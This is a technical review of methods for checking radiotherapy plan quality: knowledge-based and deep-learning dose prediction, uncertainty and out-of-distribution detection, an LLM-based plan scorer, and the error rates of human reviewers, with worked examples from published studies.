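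*A comparison of two methodologies for radiotherapy treatment plan optimization and QA* (Geng, Giaddui and colleagues, 2021) compared PlanIQ with Varian's RapidPlan on plans from three American trials. For head-and-neck cancer, the two predictions agreed closely. One submitted plan had a mean parotid dose more than 40 Gy above both predictions, and a new plan lowered it by 39 Gy and treated the target better. A scorecard would presumably have caught that plan too. For lung cancer, PlanIQ's estimate of the mean heart dose was on average 8.6 Gy lower than a new plan could achieve. PlanIQ ignores beam angles, and some of these patients were treated from only a few angles. No single slider position worked for all the lung patients, so a clinic using PlanIQ for lung cancer would pursue many improvements that aren't achievable.

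### Predicting the histogram from past plans

Clinics mostly buy RapidPlan to make plans, but a planner can also use it to check an existing plan against the dose-volume histogram (DVH) ranges it predicts. The predictions take about two minutes. Tol, Dahele and colleagues (2015), in *Can knowledge-based DVH predictions be used for automated, individualized quality assurance*, tried this in Amsterdam with a library of 90 head-and-neck plans. They allowed the mean dose to exceed the middle of the predicted range by 3 Gy for the salivary glands, 5 Gy for the mouth and 7 Gy for the swallowing muscles. Ten of 20 manual plans and four of 20 automated plans failed, and replanning confirmed the predicted gains. The predictions were too optimistic for organs that overlapped the target heavily, so a flag on such an organ is weaker evidence that a better plan was achievable.

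The range is useful only if it is narrow, which requires a consistent library. Cao, Gronberg and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge‐based planning for the radiation therapy treatment plan quality assurance*, trained RapidPlan twice on the same 25 patients at MD Anderson, once with their manual plans and once with plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant. The predicted range for the left parotid's mean dose was 13.2 Gy wide with the manual plans and 3.0 Gy wide with the automated ones. Suppose both ranges are centred on 22 Gy and the clinic flags any plan more than 3 Gy above the top of the range. The clinic would flag plans above 31.6 Gy with the first model and above 26.5 Gy with the second, so it would flag the 30 Gy plan only with the second.

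Two dosimetrists then made plans for another 25 patients that were deliberately mediocre but within the hospital's dose limits. The model trained on automated plans flagged 45 poorly spared structures in 22 of these plans, and automated replanning improved the sparing of all 45. Three oncologists reviewed the plans without seeing the model's predictions. At least one of them objected to 40 of the 45 structures, but they also objected to 23 that the model had not flagged.

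### Use in clinical trials

In a trial that compares treatments across hospitals, uneven plan quality can obscure differences between the treatments. *Analysis of EORTC-1219-DAHANCA-29 trial plans* (Tol, Dahele and colleagues, 2019) compared RapidPlan's predictions with 100 plans from the EORTC-1219 head-and-neck trial. The trial's early reviews had rarely failed a plan for its dose, but based on the predictions, the average organ dose could have been lower by more than 3 Gy in 60 of the plans, more than 6 Gy in 27 and more than 9 Gy in four.

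In the new plans, the biggest gain was in the submandibular gland on the side away from the tumour, whose mean dose fell from 50.7 to 41.6 Gy. The trial had set no dose limit for that gland, so its planners may not have tried hard to spare it. The dose in the main target was slightly less uniform in the new plans, which could account for part of the gain.

Hardcastle, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Personalising treatment plan quality review with knowledge-based planning*, ran the check early enough to change treatment in a trial of focused high-dose radiotherapy for kidney cancer. Centres were supposed to submit each plan seven days before treatment. Trial staff then used RapidPlan to make a new plan for the same patient and sent back a comparison within 24 hours. They suggested an improvement if the new plan reduced the dose to an organ by at least 10% or met a limit that the centre's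 plan had broken.

Only 10 of 31 plans arrived on time, and 24 got a report. Centres replanned two patients because of the reports. One centre agreed that its plans for two other patients could be better but had no time to redo them, and another preferred its own compromise between organs. In five instances the centre's plan met a dose limit that the RapidPlan plan broke, so the benchmark was not always the better plan.

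Whether a better plan was achievable also depends on the machine. In *Radiotherapy Plan Quality Assurance in NRG Oncology Trials*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024) made new proton plans for 64 brain tumour patients and cut the maximum dose to the core of the brainstem by about 10 Gy. But they used the manufacturer's idealised data for a modern machine, and 28 of the patients had been treated with an older type of proton beam, so some of the hospitals that treated them probably couldn't have delivered the better plan.

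### Predicting the dose in every voxel

A three-dimensional dose prediction covers all the organs at once, and a reviewer can see on the scan where the dose might be reduced. A predicted DVH for a single organ doesn't show how much sparing that organ would worsen the dose elsewhere.

Gronberg, Beadle and colleagues believed that their 2022 paper, *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance*, was the first study to use a deep-learning dose prediction to check plan quality. The MD Anderson team made 245 head-and-neck plans with a RapidPlan-based method and, with an oncologist's help, selected the 112 best. They trained three networks on 90 of these plans and tested the networks' averaged predictions on the other 22. On average, the predicted mean doses to the organs were 0.33 Gy below the planned ones (standard deviation 1.40 Gy), and the predicted maximum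 doses were 0.96 Gy below (standard deviation 2.08 Gy). The predicted D95 of the targets was off by 0.4% on average.

The team ran the check on the 14 test patients most like the training data, a choice that favoured the model. They compared each patient's manually made clinical plan with the model's prediction and flagged an organ if a dose could apparently fall by at least 2 Gy, or a volume by at least 3 percentage points. Three head-and-neck oncologists from different institutions separately marked the organs they wanted spared further.

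| Organ | Plans flagged by at least one physician | Plans flagged by the model | Plans flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Oral cavity | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Jaw | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| Brain | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Parotids | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Oesophagus | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Brainstem | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Larynx, cochleas and submandibular glands | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| Total | 47 | 63 | 30 |

The model matched 30 of the physicians' 47 flags (64%) and added 33 of its own. Some of that agreement is luck, since flagging the same number of plans for each organ at random would have matched about 23. The model was most convincing for the spinal cord. In one plan the cord's maximum dose was 41.4 Gy, and the model predicted that 28.7 Gy was possible. It did worst for the oesophagus, where it predicted mean doses that were on average 5.3 Gy higher than in the clinical plans. Although the training plans had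 been heavily selected, they had not spared the oesophagus well.

The physicians seldom agreed. Gronberg and colleagues report that 83% of the organs physicians flagged were flagged by only one of the three. (The individual totals of 38, nine and six imply at least 87%, so one of the published figures must be slightly off.) The second physician objected mostly to doses to the jaw and parotids, and the third to doses to the oesophagus. Given this disagreement, we can't simply count the 33 extra flags as false alarms or the 17 missed ones as failures. The study included no new plans for the 14 patients, which would have shown which improvements were possible.

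The team did replan patients in its next study, *Deep learning–based dose prediction to improve the plan quality* (Gronberg, Jhingran and colleagues, 2023), which trained a similar model on pelvic plans for gynaecological cancers. From 16 previously treated test patients, the team replanned the five with the largest predicted gains and got close to the prediction in every case. In one, the share of the sigmoid colon receiving 40 Gy fell from 72% to 8%. In another, the original organ doses were close to the prediction except at the hips, but the fold of the lower abdomen was getting unnecessary dose. A DVH check could easily have missed that because the fold was not outlined as an organ. The team didn't replan the other 11 patients, so the study can't show how many improvable plans the model missed. In two of the 16, the planners had kept the spinal cord's maximum dose about 10 Gy below the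 prediction.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published study in which the MD Anderson check changed plans for patients awaiting treatment. The closest clinical use is in Groningen. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine safeguards there, which include independent estimates of organ doses.

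### Language models that score plans

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System*, built a plan evaluator at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona around LLaMA-4, a language model from Meta. The language model calls two other programs and summarises their results. One program lists the protocol limits that the plan breaks. The other divides each dose measure $d_i$ by its limit $L_i$ and combines the results:

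$$\text{score} = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} 100\,\frac{d_i}{L_i}\Big)^{1/n}$$

It then looks up similar past plans under the same protocol and uses them to estimate where the new plan ranks.

The researchers collected 614 plans from nine trial protocols for head-and-neck, prostate, breast and lung cancer. They report testing the system on 62 held-out plans and keeping 579 in the library, which adds up to 641 rather than 614. In all 62 test cases, the rank of the most similar past plan was within five percentile points of the true rank, and the written summary matched the two programs' results.

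However, the test was easy because the true rank follows directly from the score, and the search starts with the past plans whose scores are closest. The researchers also tuned the search on the same plans they used to test it. The matching summaries show that the language model copied the numbers correctly, but no clinician had yet judged whether the assessments were good.

The score can also rank a plan that breaks a limit above one that meets every limit. A plan with four measures at 50% of their limits scores 50, while a plan with measures at 120, 40, 40 and 30% scores 49, which counts as better. The first program would catch the broken limit, but neither program accounts for the patient's anatomy. A plan can therefore rank well because the case was easy, and the 30 Gy parotid plan could pass both programs. A language model might still help by explaining the results of a better check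 in plain words.

### False alarms and staff time

Suppose a clinic makes 200 plans a year, of which 20 could be clearly improved. A check with 80% sensitivity flags 16 of the 20 and misses 4. If its specificity is 85%, it also flags 15% of the other 180, or 27 plans. The clinic therefore has 43 flagged plans to review, of which 16 (37%) are worth changing.

If a planner needs two hours to attempt a better plan by hand, the 43 flags take 86 hours a year, and 54 of those hours produce no improvement. Each real improvement takes more than five hours of work. Automated replanning takes much less of the planner's time. The script that Tol and colleagues used on the EORTC plans produced a finished plan in about 28 minutes without manual optimisation. If a planner then spent ten minutes comparing the two plans, the 43 flags would take about seven hours of the planner's time a year. The finished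 plan also shows whether the predicted improvement was achievable.

The value of a flag depends heavily on how good the clinic's plans already are. The table keeps the same sensitivity and specificity.

| Improvable plans out of 200 | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 29 | 10% |
| 20 | 16 | 27 | 37% |
| 120 | 96 | 12 | 89% |

The last row has the same proportion of improvable plans as the EORTC trial. In the first row, planners would probably stop taking the flags seriously within months.

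Checking many organs makes 85% specificity hard to reach. If the check covers eight organs and errors are independent between them, each organ needs a specificity of 98%. The 2 Gy threshold that Gronberg and colleagues used falls well short of this. If their model's errors follow a normal distribution, the threshold would flag about 12% of mean doses and 31% of maximum doses in plans that were already as good as the model's benchmark. Their check used the maximum dose for the three organs it flagged most often, the jaw, brain and spinal cord.

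A looser threshold reduces false alarms but may miss plans that could be improved. In a separate test by Cao and colleagues, the doses to 24 of 200 organs in ordinary manual plans exceeded the top of the predicted range. With an extra margin of 3 Gy, only eight did, and all eight could be improved. Some of the other 16 may have been improvable too. In the automated plans, two organs were still flagged with the margin, both falsely. The researchers advise each clinic to find its own threshold, and Gronberg and colleagues suggest basing it on the risk of side effects, since 2 Gy matters more for some organs than for others.

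### When the planner and the checker share a fault

Suppose a hospital's planners have always given a certain kind of patient 30 Gy to the parotid when 22 Gy was possible. An AI planner trained on their plans will aim for about 30 Gy, and a checker trained on the same plans will also predict about 30 Gy, so it won't flag the unnecessary dose.

Suppose that ten of the 20 improvable plans in the clinic with 200 plans come from a habit of this kind. The check misses those ten and finds 80% of the other ten, so it catches eight of the 20 and its real sensitivity is 40%. It still raises 27 false alarms. The clinic won't notice the lower sensitivity if it tests the check against its own past plans, because those plans reflect the same habit.

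Both Dutch prostate studies trained their checkers on plans from the automated planner they were checking. A checker trained this way can find plans that fall below the planner's usual standard, but it can't detect that the standard itself is too low.

A clinic can reduce the overlap by training the checker on different plans, either its own best ones or those from a hospital with a strong record. Another hospital's plans also reflect that hospital's preferences, so the checker will sometimes flag a deliberate compromise. An adjustable predictor like the one from Boyer-Chammard and colleagues might avoid this, but they built it to make plans, and its value as a check is unknown. Whichever plans the clinic uses, it should keep the AI planner's output out of the checker's library, or the checker will become more like the planner.

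The clinic can also choose a checker that works on a different principle from the planner. *Evaluation of auto‐planning in IMRT and VMAT for head and neck cancer* pairs Pinnacle's automated planner with PlanIQ and gives PlanIQ's independence from past planning as an advantage. But Pinnacle can also use PlanIQ's predictions as planning goals, and then PlanIQ is no longer an independent check.

All these methods take the outlines as given, so the outlines need a check of their own.

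To find out what its checker misses, a clinic could have a skilled planner replan a random sample of the plans that passed, perhaps two a month. This would take about four hours a month at the rate assumed above, and after a year the clinic would have 24 cases. It could also plant mediocre plans, as Cao and colleagues did.

### What clinics can buy

RapidPlan runs inside Eclipse, Varian's planning system, so it suits clinics that already use Eclipse. It needs a library of consistent plans for each type of tumour, and *Implementation, Dosimetric Assessment, and Treatment Validation of Knowledge-Based Planning (KBP) Models* describes training and validating a head-and-neck model as time-intensive. Poor plans in the library distort the predictions. Tol's team in Amsterdam replanned 19 outliers in a first round of cleaning and 15 in a second. The clinic must also rebuild the library when its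 dose limits change. A ready-made model can save some of this work. Alpuche Aviles, Cordero Marcos and colleagues (2018) developed prostate and head-and-neck models for that purpose in *Creation of knowledge‐based planning models intended for large scale distribution*.

PlanIQ is a separate program that needs only the scan, the outlines and the prescription, so a clinic can start using it sooner. But the clinic has to find a sensible slider position for each tumour site, and may not find one for some lung treatments. The overlap-histogram tools and the MD Anderson and Mayo systems came out of hospital research, and a clinic that wanted to copy them would need its own programmers.

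Much of the evidence for using RapidPlan as a check has some connection to its maker, Varian. The company helps fund the MD Anderson team that produced the Cao and Gronberg studies. A Varian employee co-wrote the paper on models for distribution, and Kevin Moore, whose earlier ties to the company included licensing agreements, co-wrote the kidney trial report. Geng and colleagues had public funding for their comparison and declare no conflicts of interest. Their results support both products for head-and-neck and spinal treatments, but only RapidPlan for the lung. A clinic that already plans with RapidPlan would still do better to check its head-and-neck plans with something else.

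## Detecting patients the model was not trained for

A dose prediction is most reliable for patients who resemble those in the training data. For other patients, the network still returns a complete dose distribution, which may look just as plausible. This problem affects AI planners and any plan-quality checker that uses a predicted dose. In *Can input reconstruction be used to directly estimate uncertainty*, Huet-Dastarac, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) blame the slow clinical adoption of dose prediction mainly on a lack of reliable, easily installed checks. One such check would warn when a particular prediction should not be trusted.

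### Cases that defeat a model

A patient with a metal hip is a common example of one the model was not trained for. According to RaySearch's *Deep Learning Planning*, a product description, the company's models receive the outlines of targets and organs but not the scan itself, so they cannot detect an implant that nobody has outlined. The predicted dose may then depend on beams that pass through metal, which weakens and scatters them.

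The model also lacks information when someone forgets to outline an organ. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) trained networks on the public OpenKBP plans and filled the input with zeros for any organ without an outline. This input is the same whether someone forgot to outline a parotid gland or a surgeon removed it, so the network may not spare a gland that is still there.

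A new scanner can change how the same tissue appears in the image. Such changes in appearance can make a network much less accurate, as happened with microscope slides in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*. The networks classified slides from their own hospital perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. (The AUC measures how well a score separates two groups, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.) On slides that other centres had stained differently, the AUC fell to between 0.63 and 0.69. A dose network that uses only outlines is less exposed to this problem, but its predictions can still suffer if AI drew the outlines on the unfamiliar scan.

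Dose predictors can also fail when a patient's prescription differs from those in the training data. Boyer-Chammard and colleagues point out that most published predictors were trained on patients with a single tumour site and prescription protocol. A network trained only on 70 Gy targets may well predict about 70 Gy for a patient who should receive 60 Gy.

Software can detect several of these cases with simple rules that compare the prescription, the scanner and the list of outlined structures with the permitted use the clinic defined in advance. Rules are harder to write for unusual anatomy, such as a bowel loop that an old operation has left beside the target, so researchers have looked for more general measures.

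### Repeated predictions and ensembles

During training, many networks switch off a random share of their units in each round, so that the result never depends too heavily on any one of them. This is called dropout. Normally, all the units are active once training is over. In Monte Carlo dropout, the software keeps switching units off at random and predicts the same patient's dose $T$ times. The final prediction for voxel $i$ is the mean of the runs, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

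$$\bar d_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_i^{(t)}, \qquad u_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(d_i^{(t)} - \bar d_i\big)^2}$$

If five runs give a voxel 20, 21, 22, 23 and 24 Gy, the prediction is 22 Gy and the uncertainty is 1.6 Gy.

An ensemble uses the same formulas, but each prediction comes from a separately trained network. The networks start from different random weights or, in a variant called bagging, are trained on different parts of the training data. Their predictions should be similar for patients like those in the training data, but can differ for unfamiliar patients because training did not constrain the predictions there.

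Both methods multiply the computing needed. *Uncertainty estimation for reliable neural network-based radiotherapy dose modelling* (Schneider, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports about ten times as much for ten dropout runs and six times as much for six networks. *A comparison of Monte Carlo dropout and bootstrap aggregation* (Nguyen, Sadeghnejad Barkousaraie and colleagues, 2020) reports about 12 seconds per patient for either dropout or bagging, which hardly matters in ordinary planning but matters more when the patient is already on the treatment couch.

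### Networks that estimate their own error

An evidential model gets its uncertainty from a single run. Tan, Wang and McBeth (2024), in *Deep Evidential Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Prediction*, trained a network to return four numbers for each voxel. One is the predicted dose, and the other three ($\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\nu$) give two kinds of uncertainty:

$$U_{\text{data}} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad U_{\text{model}} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

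The first uncertainty is noise in the data, which more training patients would not remove. The second reflects gaps in what the model has learned, so it should be high for unfamiliar patients. Both are variances. With $\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 8$ and $\nu = 4$, they are 4 and 1 Gy², or standard deviations of 2 and 1 Gy. The number $\nu$ works roughly like a count of similar examples, and if it fell to 1, the second standard deviation would rise to 2 Gy. Tan and colleagues apply the formulas to a rescaled dose and convert the results back. The original version of the method trained erratically on their data, so they had to rewrite its penalty function and tune it at length.

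Schneider and colleagues also tested a simpler design, in which they froze a trained dose network and trained an extra output to estimate its error. This added almost no computing time. In both designs, the network learns to estimate its uncertainty from the training patients, so the estimate may be wrong for a patient unlike them.

### Distance from the training data

Another approach ignores the predicted dose and measures how unusual the patient is. The software describes each patient by a list of features $z$, such as organ volumes and overlaps or the network's internal values. It then calculates how far a new patient lies from the training average $\mu$:

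$$D = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together, so a large bladder counts for less if bladders vary a lot. With one feature, $D$ is the number of standard deviations from the average. Varian's software produces this kind of report for the plans in a RapidPlan library. In a prostate library from San Diego, an average of 3.97% of the rectum overlapped the target, with a standard deviation of 2.49 percentage points. The report flags a patient with an overlap of 12.61%, which is 3.5 standard deviations above the average.

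That report covers plans already in the library, but a clinic could do the same calculation for each new patient. The result is easy to explain to a physician. However, the calculation misses anything that isn't among the features, and a rare anatomy may still be easy to plan.

Reconstruction error needs no hand-picked features. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues added a second branch to a dose network, which rebuilds the CT scan from the compressed code inside the network. For the set $B$ of voxels inside the body, the error is

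$$R = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B}\big(x_i - \hat x_i\big)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the original scan and $\hat x_i$ the rebuilt one. After training on one kind of patient, the branch rebuilds similar scans well and others badly. The method gives one number per patient and doesn't show where the problem lies.

### A conformal interval, worked through

None of these numbers comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction adds one by looking at the errors a finished model made on patients outside its training set. The steps are short. For each of $n$ such calibration patients, take the difference between the predicted and delivered dose, for instance the mean dose to the left parotid. Sort the differences by size. For an error rate $\varepsilon$, the half-width of the interval is the $k$-th smallest, where

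$$k = \big\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \big\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 patients and a 10% error rate, $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$. Suppose that the 90th smallest error is 3.4 Gy. If the model predicts 22 Gy for the next patient, the interval runs from 18.6 to 25.4 Gy.

The guarantee assumes that the new patient is comparable with the other 99. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. In 90 of those places it is no larger than 3.4 Gy, so the interval contains the delivered dose at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds for any model and any pattern of errors, so a clinic could apply the method even to a closed commercial product.

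Suppose the hospital replaces its scanner and the model's errors double. The 99 errors came from the old scanner, so the new patient's error is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the same interval contains the delivered dose only 59% of the time, but the software would still show 18.6 to 25.4 Gy and label it a 90% interval.

The clinic can restore the guarantee by recalibrating with patients from the new scanner. A 90% interval requires at least nine of these patients, and with only nine, the largest error among them sets the interval's width. *Subgroup-Specific Risk-Controlled Dose Estimation in Radiotherapy* (2024) tests a related method for dose calculation, which controls the error rate separately in different regions of the image. Some of the test patients had tumours at a site that was missing from the training data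 but present in the calibration data.

Even if the scanner stays the same, the guarantee holds only on average across patients. The intervals could contain the true value for 92% of ordinary patients but only 52% of an unusual group, and the overall figure would still be 90% if that group made up 5% of all patients.

Brodeur and colleagues applied the method to the whole dose distribution. Voxels within one patient are not independent cases, so each patient has to contribute a single error. The strict version uses the largest error in any voxel, and the looser version uses the error that 90% of the voxels stay within. The researchers divided 100 OpenKBP patients at random into calibration and test halves, and repeated this 25 times. With both versions, the intervals contained the true dose in the required share of voxels for about 90% of the test patients, but they were very wide. In the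 organs at risk, the typical width was 37 to 80 Gy for the strict version and 15 to 18 Gy for the looser one, depending on the settings. The researchers had capped doses at 80 Gy, so an 80 Gy interval covers every possible dose.

Intervals for a few dose measures, as in the parotid example, would probably be more useful than intervals for single voxels, which Brodeur and colleagues also recommend moving away from. All their patients came from one collection, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the guarantee fails at another hospital.

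### Does uncertainty rise with the error?

In most tests, uncertainty is higher where the error is larger. Tan and colleagues compared three methods on the same 100 OpenKBP patients. The last two columns give the rank correlation between uncertainty and error, where 1 would mean that ranking the voxels or patients by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking them by error.

| Method | Average error | Correlation across voxels | Correlation across patients |
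|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, 30 runs | 3.28 Gy | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 3.10 Gy | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Evidential model | 3.09 Gy | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The uncertainties were in the right order but too small. The average error was around twice the typical uncertainty, whereas for normally distributed errors it should be about 0.8 times, so the uncertainties needed to be two to three times larger. Schneider and colleagues corrected this, a step called calibration, by using patients they had held back to match each level of uncertainty to the error that occurred. For dropout, the average gap between uncertainty and error fell from 6.57 times the stated uncertainty to 0.14 times.

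Other results are weaker. Schneider and colleagues cite a correlation of only 0.27 inside the target and 0.55 in the rest of the body for the bagging method of Nguyen and colleagues. In Huet-Dastarac and colleagues' study of proton plans, the correlation across patients was 0.45 for an ensemble, about 0.6 for dropout and 0.62 for reconstruction error. The ensemble did best across patients in one study and worst in the other, so a clinic can't choose a method from the literature alone.

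A correlation also doesn't show how many bad cases a warning would catch. Schneider and colleagues measured this for a network that calculates the dose from single beam segments, a different task from predicting a plan. A segment failed if fewer than 95% of its points agreed with a full physics simulation within 3% and 3 mm. They set each warning threshold using one group of patients, aiming for a 10% failure rate among unflagged segments, and tested it on another group.

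| Method | Bad segments caught | Good segments flagged | Share of flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 77% | 52% | 19% |
| Extra output for the error | 66% | 36% | 22% |
| Ensemble | 49% | 18% | 30% |

These figures imply that about 14% of all segments failed. Among segments without a warning, 7 to 9% failed. The warnings therefore cut the failure rate by a third to a half, but staff or slower software would have to recheck between a quarter and just over half of all segments. That could be worthwhile if a computer does the rechecking, but it would not work if a physicist had to check each flagged segment.

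Tests on unfamiliar patients are rarer. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues trained their network on cancers of the oropharynx and then gave it ten patients with tumours elsewhere in the head and neck. Reconstruction error separated the two groups by 34 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for the ensemble and at most 1.2 for dropout. Dropout would have missed many of the ten. But these patients had no reference dose, so nobody knows whether the network planned their treatment badly. A method that reliably recognises a different tumour site can still flag good predictions.

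Tan and colleagues simulated something closer to a faulty scan by adding heavy random noise to the CT images. The ensemble's uncertainty shifted noticeably, while the uncertainty from dropout and the evidential model's $U_{\text{model}}$ hardly changed. They interpret this as a sign that the latter two reflect gaps in what the model has learned rather than noise, which is reasonable in theory. In a clinic, however, either could fail to flag a badly degraded scan. The noise may not have changed the predicted dose much, though, since the outlines contain most of the information a dose network needs.

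The lymphoma study had partial success with dropout. Its threshold rejected more than half of the slides from other centres and at most a tenth of the hospital's own, but many of the slides that the networks were bad at classifying would still have passed.

### Catching abnormal MRI scans at the start

A faulty image can affect the outlines, the dose prediction and the dose calculation, so it makes sense to look for it first. Kadhim, Rogowski and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies*, did this for prostate patients in Lund, Sweden, who are planned from MRI alone. Software there converts the MRI into a synthetic CT, which the planning system needs to calculate the dose. In one example, a patient had a metal hip, and the synthetic CT showed soft tissue in its place. (The manufacturer does not permit the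 software for patients with hip implants.)

The detector learned only from normal scans, 384 of them from a single scanner. One network compresses each slice into a grid of codes. A second learns to fill in hidden codes from their neighbours. On a new scan, the software adds up two signs of trouble: codes to which the second network assigns a low probability, and areas where the scan differs from a "healed" version made with the filled-in codes.

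The detector's AUC was 0.97 for artificial faults such as noise and motion, 0.95 for real abnormal pelvic scans, and 0.81 for a separate version trained on brain scans. With the threshold set to flag 5% of normal pelvic scans, the detector caught about 91% of both the artificial faults and the real abnormal scans. If one scan in a hundred were abnormal, it would give about nine correct warnings and 50 false ones per 1,000 patients.

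The figure for real faults needs some caution. The detector missed all five patients with a hydrogel spacer, a gel that physicians inject to push the rectum away from the prostate. Missing five of the 36 abnormal scans means it detected at most 86%, so the published figures are slightly inconsistent. At least 22 of the 36 were also taken with different scan settings, and the detector may have reacted partly to the settings rather than to the implant or applicator.

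The main limitation of this detector is that it checks images, not doses. Kadhim and colleagues did not test whether flagged scans led to worse plans, or whether plans from unflagged scans were sound. *Modeling dose uncertainty in cone-beam computed tomography* describes a way to link image uncertainty to dose by generating many plausible synthetic CTs for the same patient and estimating how much the calculated dose varies between them. The detector could then avoid flagging uncertain parts of an image that barely change the dose.

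### Uncertain voxels and confident mistakes

High uncertainty in some voxels does not necessarily mean that the plan is unsafe. If the dose falls by 3 Gy per millimetre at the edge of a target, two plans that place this fall-off 2 mm apart differ by 6 Gy in the same voxel, and both may be fine. Differences in physicians' preferences also increase uncertainty. If past plans spared either the left or the right parotid, the dose range for each gland must include both high and low doses. Brodeur and colleagues note that these ranges also allow a plan with a high dose to both glands, which no physician would want.

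A map of voxel uncertainty also does not show how uncertain an organ's mean dose is. Suppose a gland has 400 voxels, each with an uncertainty of 4 Gy. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel and the mean is uncertain by only 0.2 Gy. If they are fully correlated, the mean is uncertain by the full 4 Gy. Software can estimate the uncertainty of the mean by calculating the mean dose in each dropout run or ensemble member and measuring how much the results vary.

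Mistakes are more dangerous when all the networks in an ensemble agree on them, which can happen because they learn from the same plans. If every training patient received 70 Gy, the networks may all predict 70 Gy for a patient who should get 60 Gy. If the networks don't take the scan as input, metal in the patient's hip won't change how closely they agree. *Toward Actionable Digital Twins for Radiation-Based Imaging and Therapy* (2026) shows an example patient for whom dropout produced narrow uncertainty ranges around dose-volume curves that were visibly inaccurate.

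These methods also can't detect a bad planning habit in the training data, because the model repeats the habit with low uncertainty and a conformal interval only shows that the prediction matches past practice.

### What a clinic could install

| Method | Faults it can catch | Faults it misses | Effort | Evidence in dose prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for inputs | Missing outline, wrong prescription, unapproved scanner | Anything nobody listed | Low | Little published testing, but easy to test locally |
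| Dropout or ensemble | Patients on whom the predictions disagree | Errors that all the predictions share | Needs access to the network | Several studies on past patients |
| Evidential model | Similar to an ensemble, in one run | Errors learned from the training data | Needs a new network and careful tuning | One study on public data |
| Distance in features | Unusual size, shape or overlap | Anything outside the features | Low for simple geometry | Limited |
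| Reconstruction error | Scans unlike the training scans | Normal-looking scans with wrong outlines or prescriptions | Needs an extra network branch | Ten unfamiliar patients |
| Conformal interval | Predictions whose likely error is too large to accept | Changes since calibration | About 100 past patients | One study, without a change of hospital |

Clinics should start with the rules, which need few resources, raise alarms that are easy to understand, and catch some errors that an ensemble would miss because its models all agree. Measuring geometric distance is a sensible second step because it needs only the outlines. A clinic that buys a closed product usually can't add dropout or train an ensemble, so it depends on the vendor for those methods.

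It is unclear whether any commercial planning system warns users that a new patient is unlike its training data. RaySearch describes the output of its models as a dose for every voxel and mentions no measure of uncertainty. Its *RayStation v2026 Instructions for Use* (2026) restricts each model to the uses listed in the model's data sheet, and asks users to take extra care when verifying the quality of automated plans because people are less involved in making them. Staff therefore have to do much of the work of recognising unsuitable patients.

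A hospital can ask each vendor whether the software warns users when a patient differs from those it was trained on, and what share of bad predictions the warning catches. A physicist can also test the warning in an afternoon by deleting an outline or changing the prescription in a copy of an ordinary case and checking whether a warning appears.

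## What human reviewers catch, and how much they should intervene

A medical physicist and an oncologist still have to review every plan before treatment, however the clinic made it. Many departments also discuss new patients at a weekly meeting called chart rounds. The automatic checks depend on the same people, who have to decide what to do about each warning.

### How many errors reviewers find

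In *Quality control quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford, Terezakis and colleagues studied incidents from two American clinics, including 292 that could have done serious harm. They judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each incident. The physics review could have caught 63% and no other single check reached 50%, but seven checks together could have caught 97%. These figures are upper limits because they assume that reviewers notice every error a check could reveal.

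In practice, reviewers catch far fewer errors than they could. Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, studied three years of serious near misses at one institution. Of the 125 errors that reached the physics review and could have been caught there, physicists caught 47 (38%). The true rate could be lower, since errors that nobody found are not in the records, or higher, if physicists corrected some errors on the spot without reporting them.

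Tests with planted errors avoid this problem because the researchers know how many errors there are. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 kinds of error into six mock charts. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, added faulty plans to a department's weekly meetings. Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of a checklist*, gave each reviewer ten automated plans from the Radiation Planning Assistant, five of which had an error such as treatment of the wrong side of the body.

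| Study | Reviewers | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gopan and colleagues, mock charts | 8 physicists | 67% |
| Talcott and colleagues, chart rounds | Physicians at the meeting | 55% |
| Nealon and colleagues, automated plans | 8 physicists, no checklist | 68% |
| | The same 8, with a checklist | 88% |
| | 8 trainee physicists, no checklist | 53% |
| | 6 other trainees, with a checklist | 70% |

(The published average of 2.9 errors per trainee without the checklist would make that figure 58%.)

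On average, physicists caught errors about as often in automated plans as in mock charts, but the planted errors were different, so automated plans may still be harder to review. Detection also varied widely from one error to another. Physicists reviewing the mock charts caught a dose that differed from the prescription 92% of the time, but none of them noticed that a plan used the wrong CT scan. In the automated plans, only a quarter of the physicists without a checklist noticed that the overall dose was scaled wrongly.

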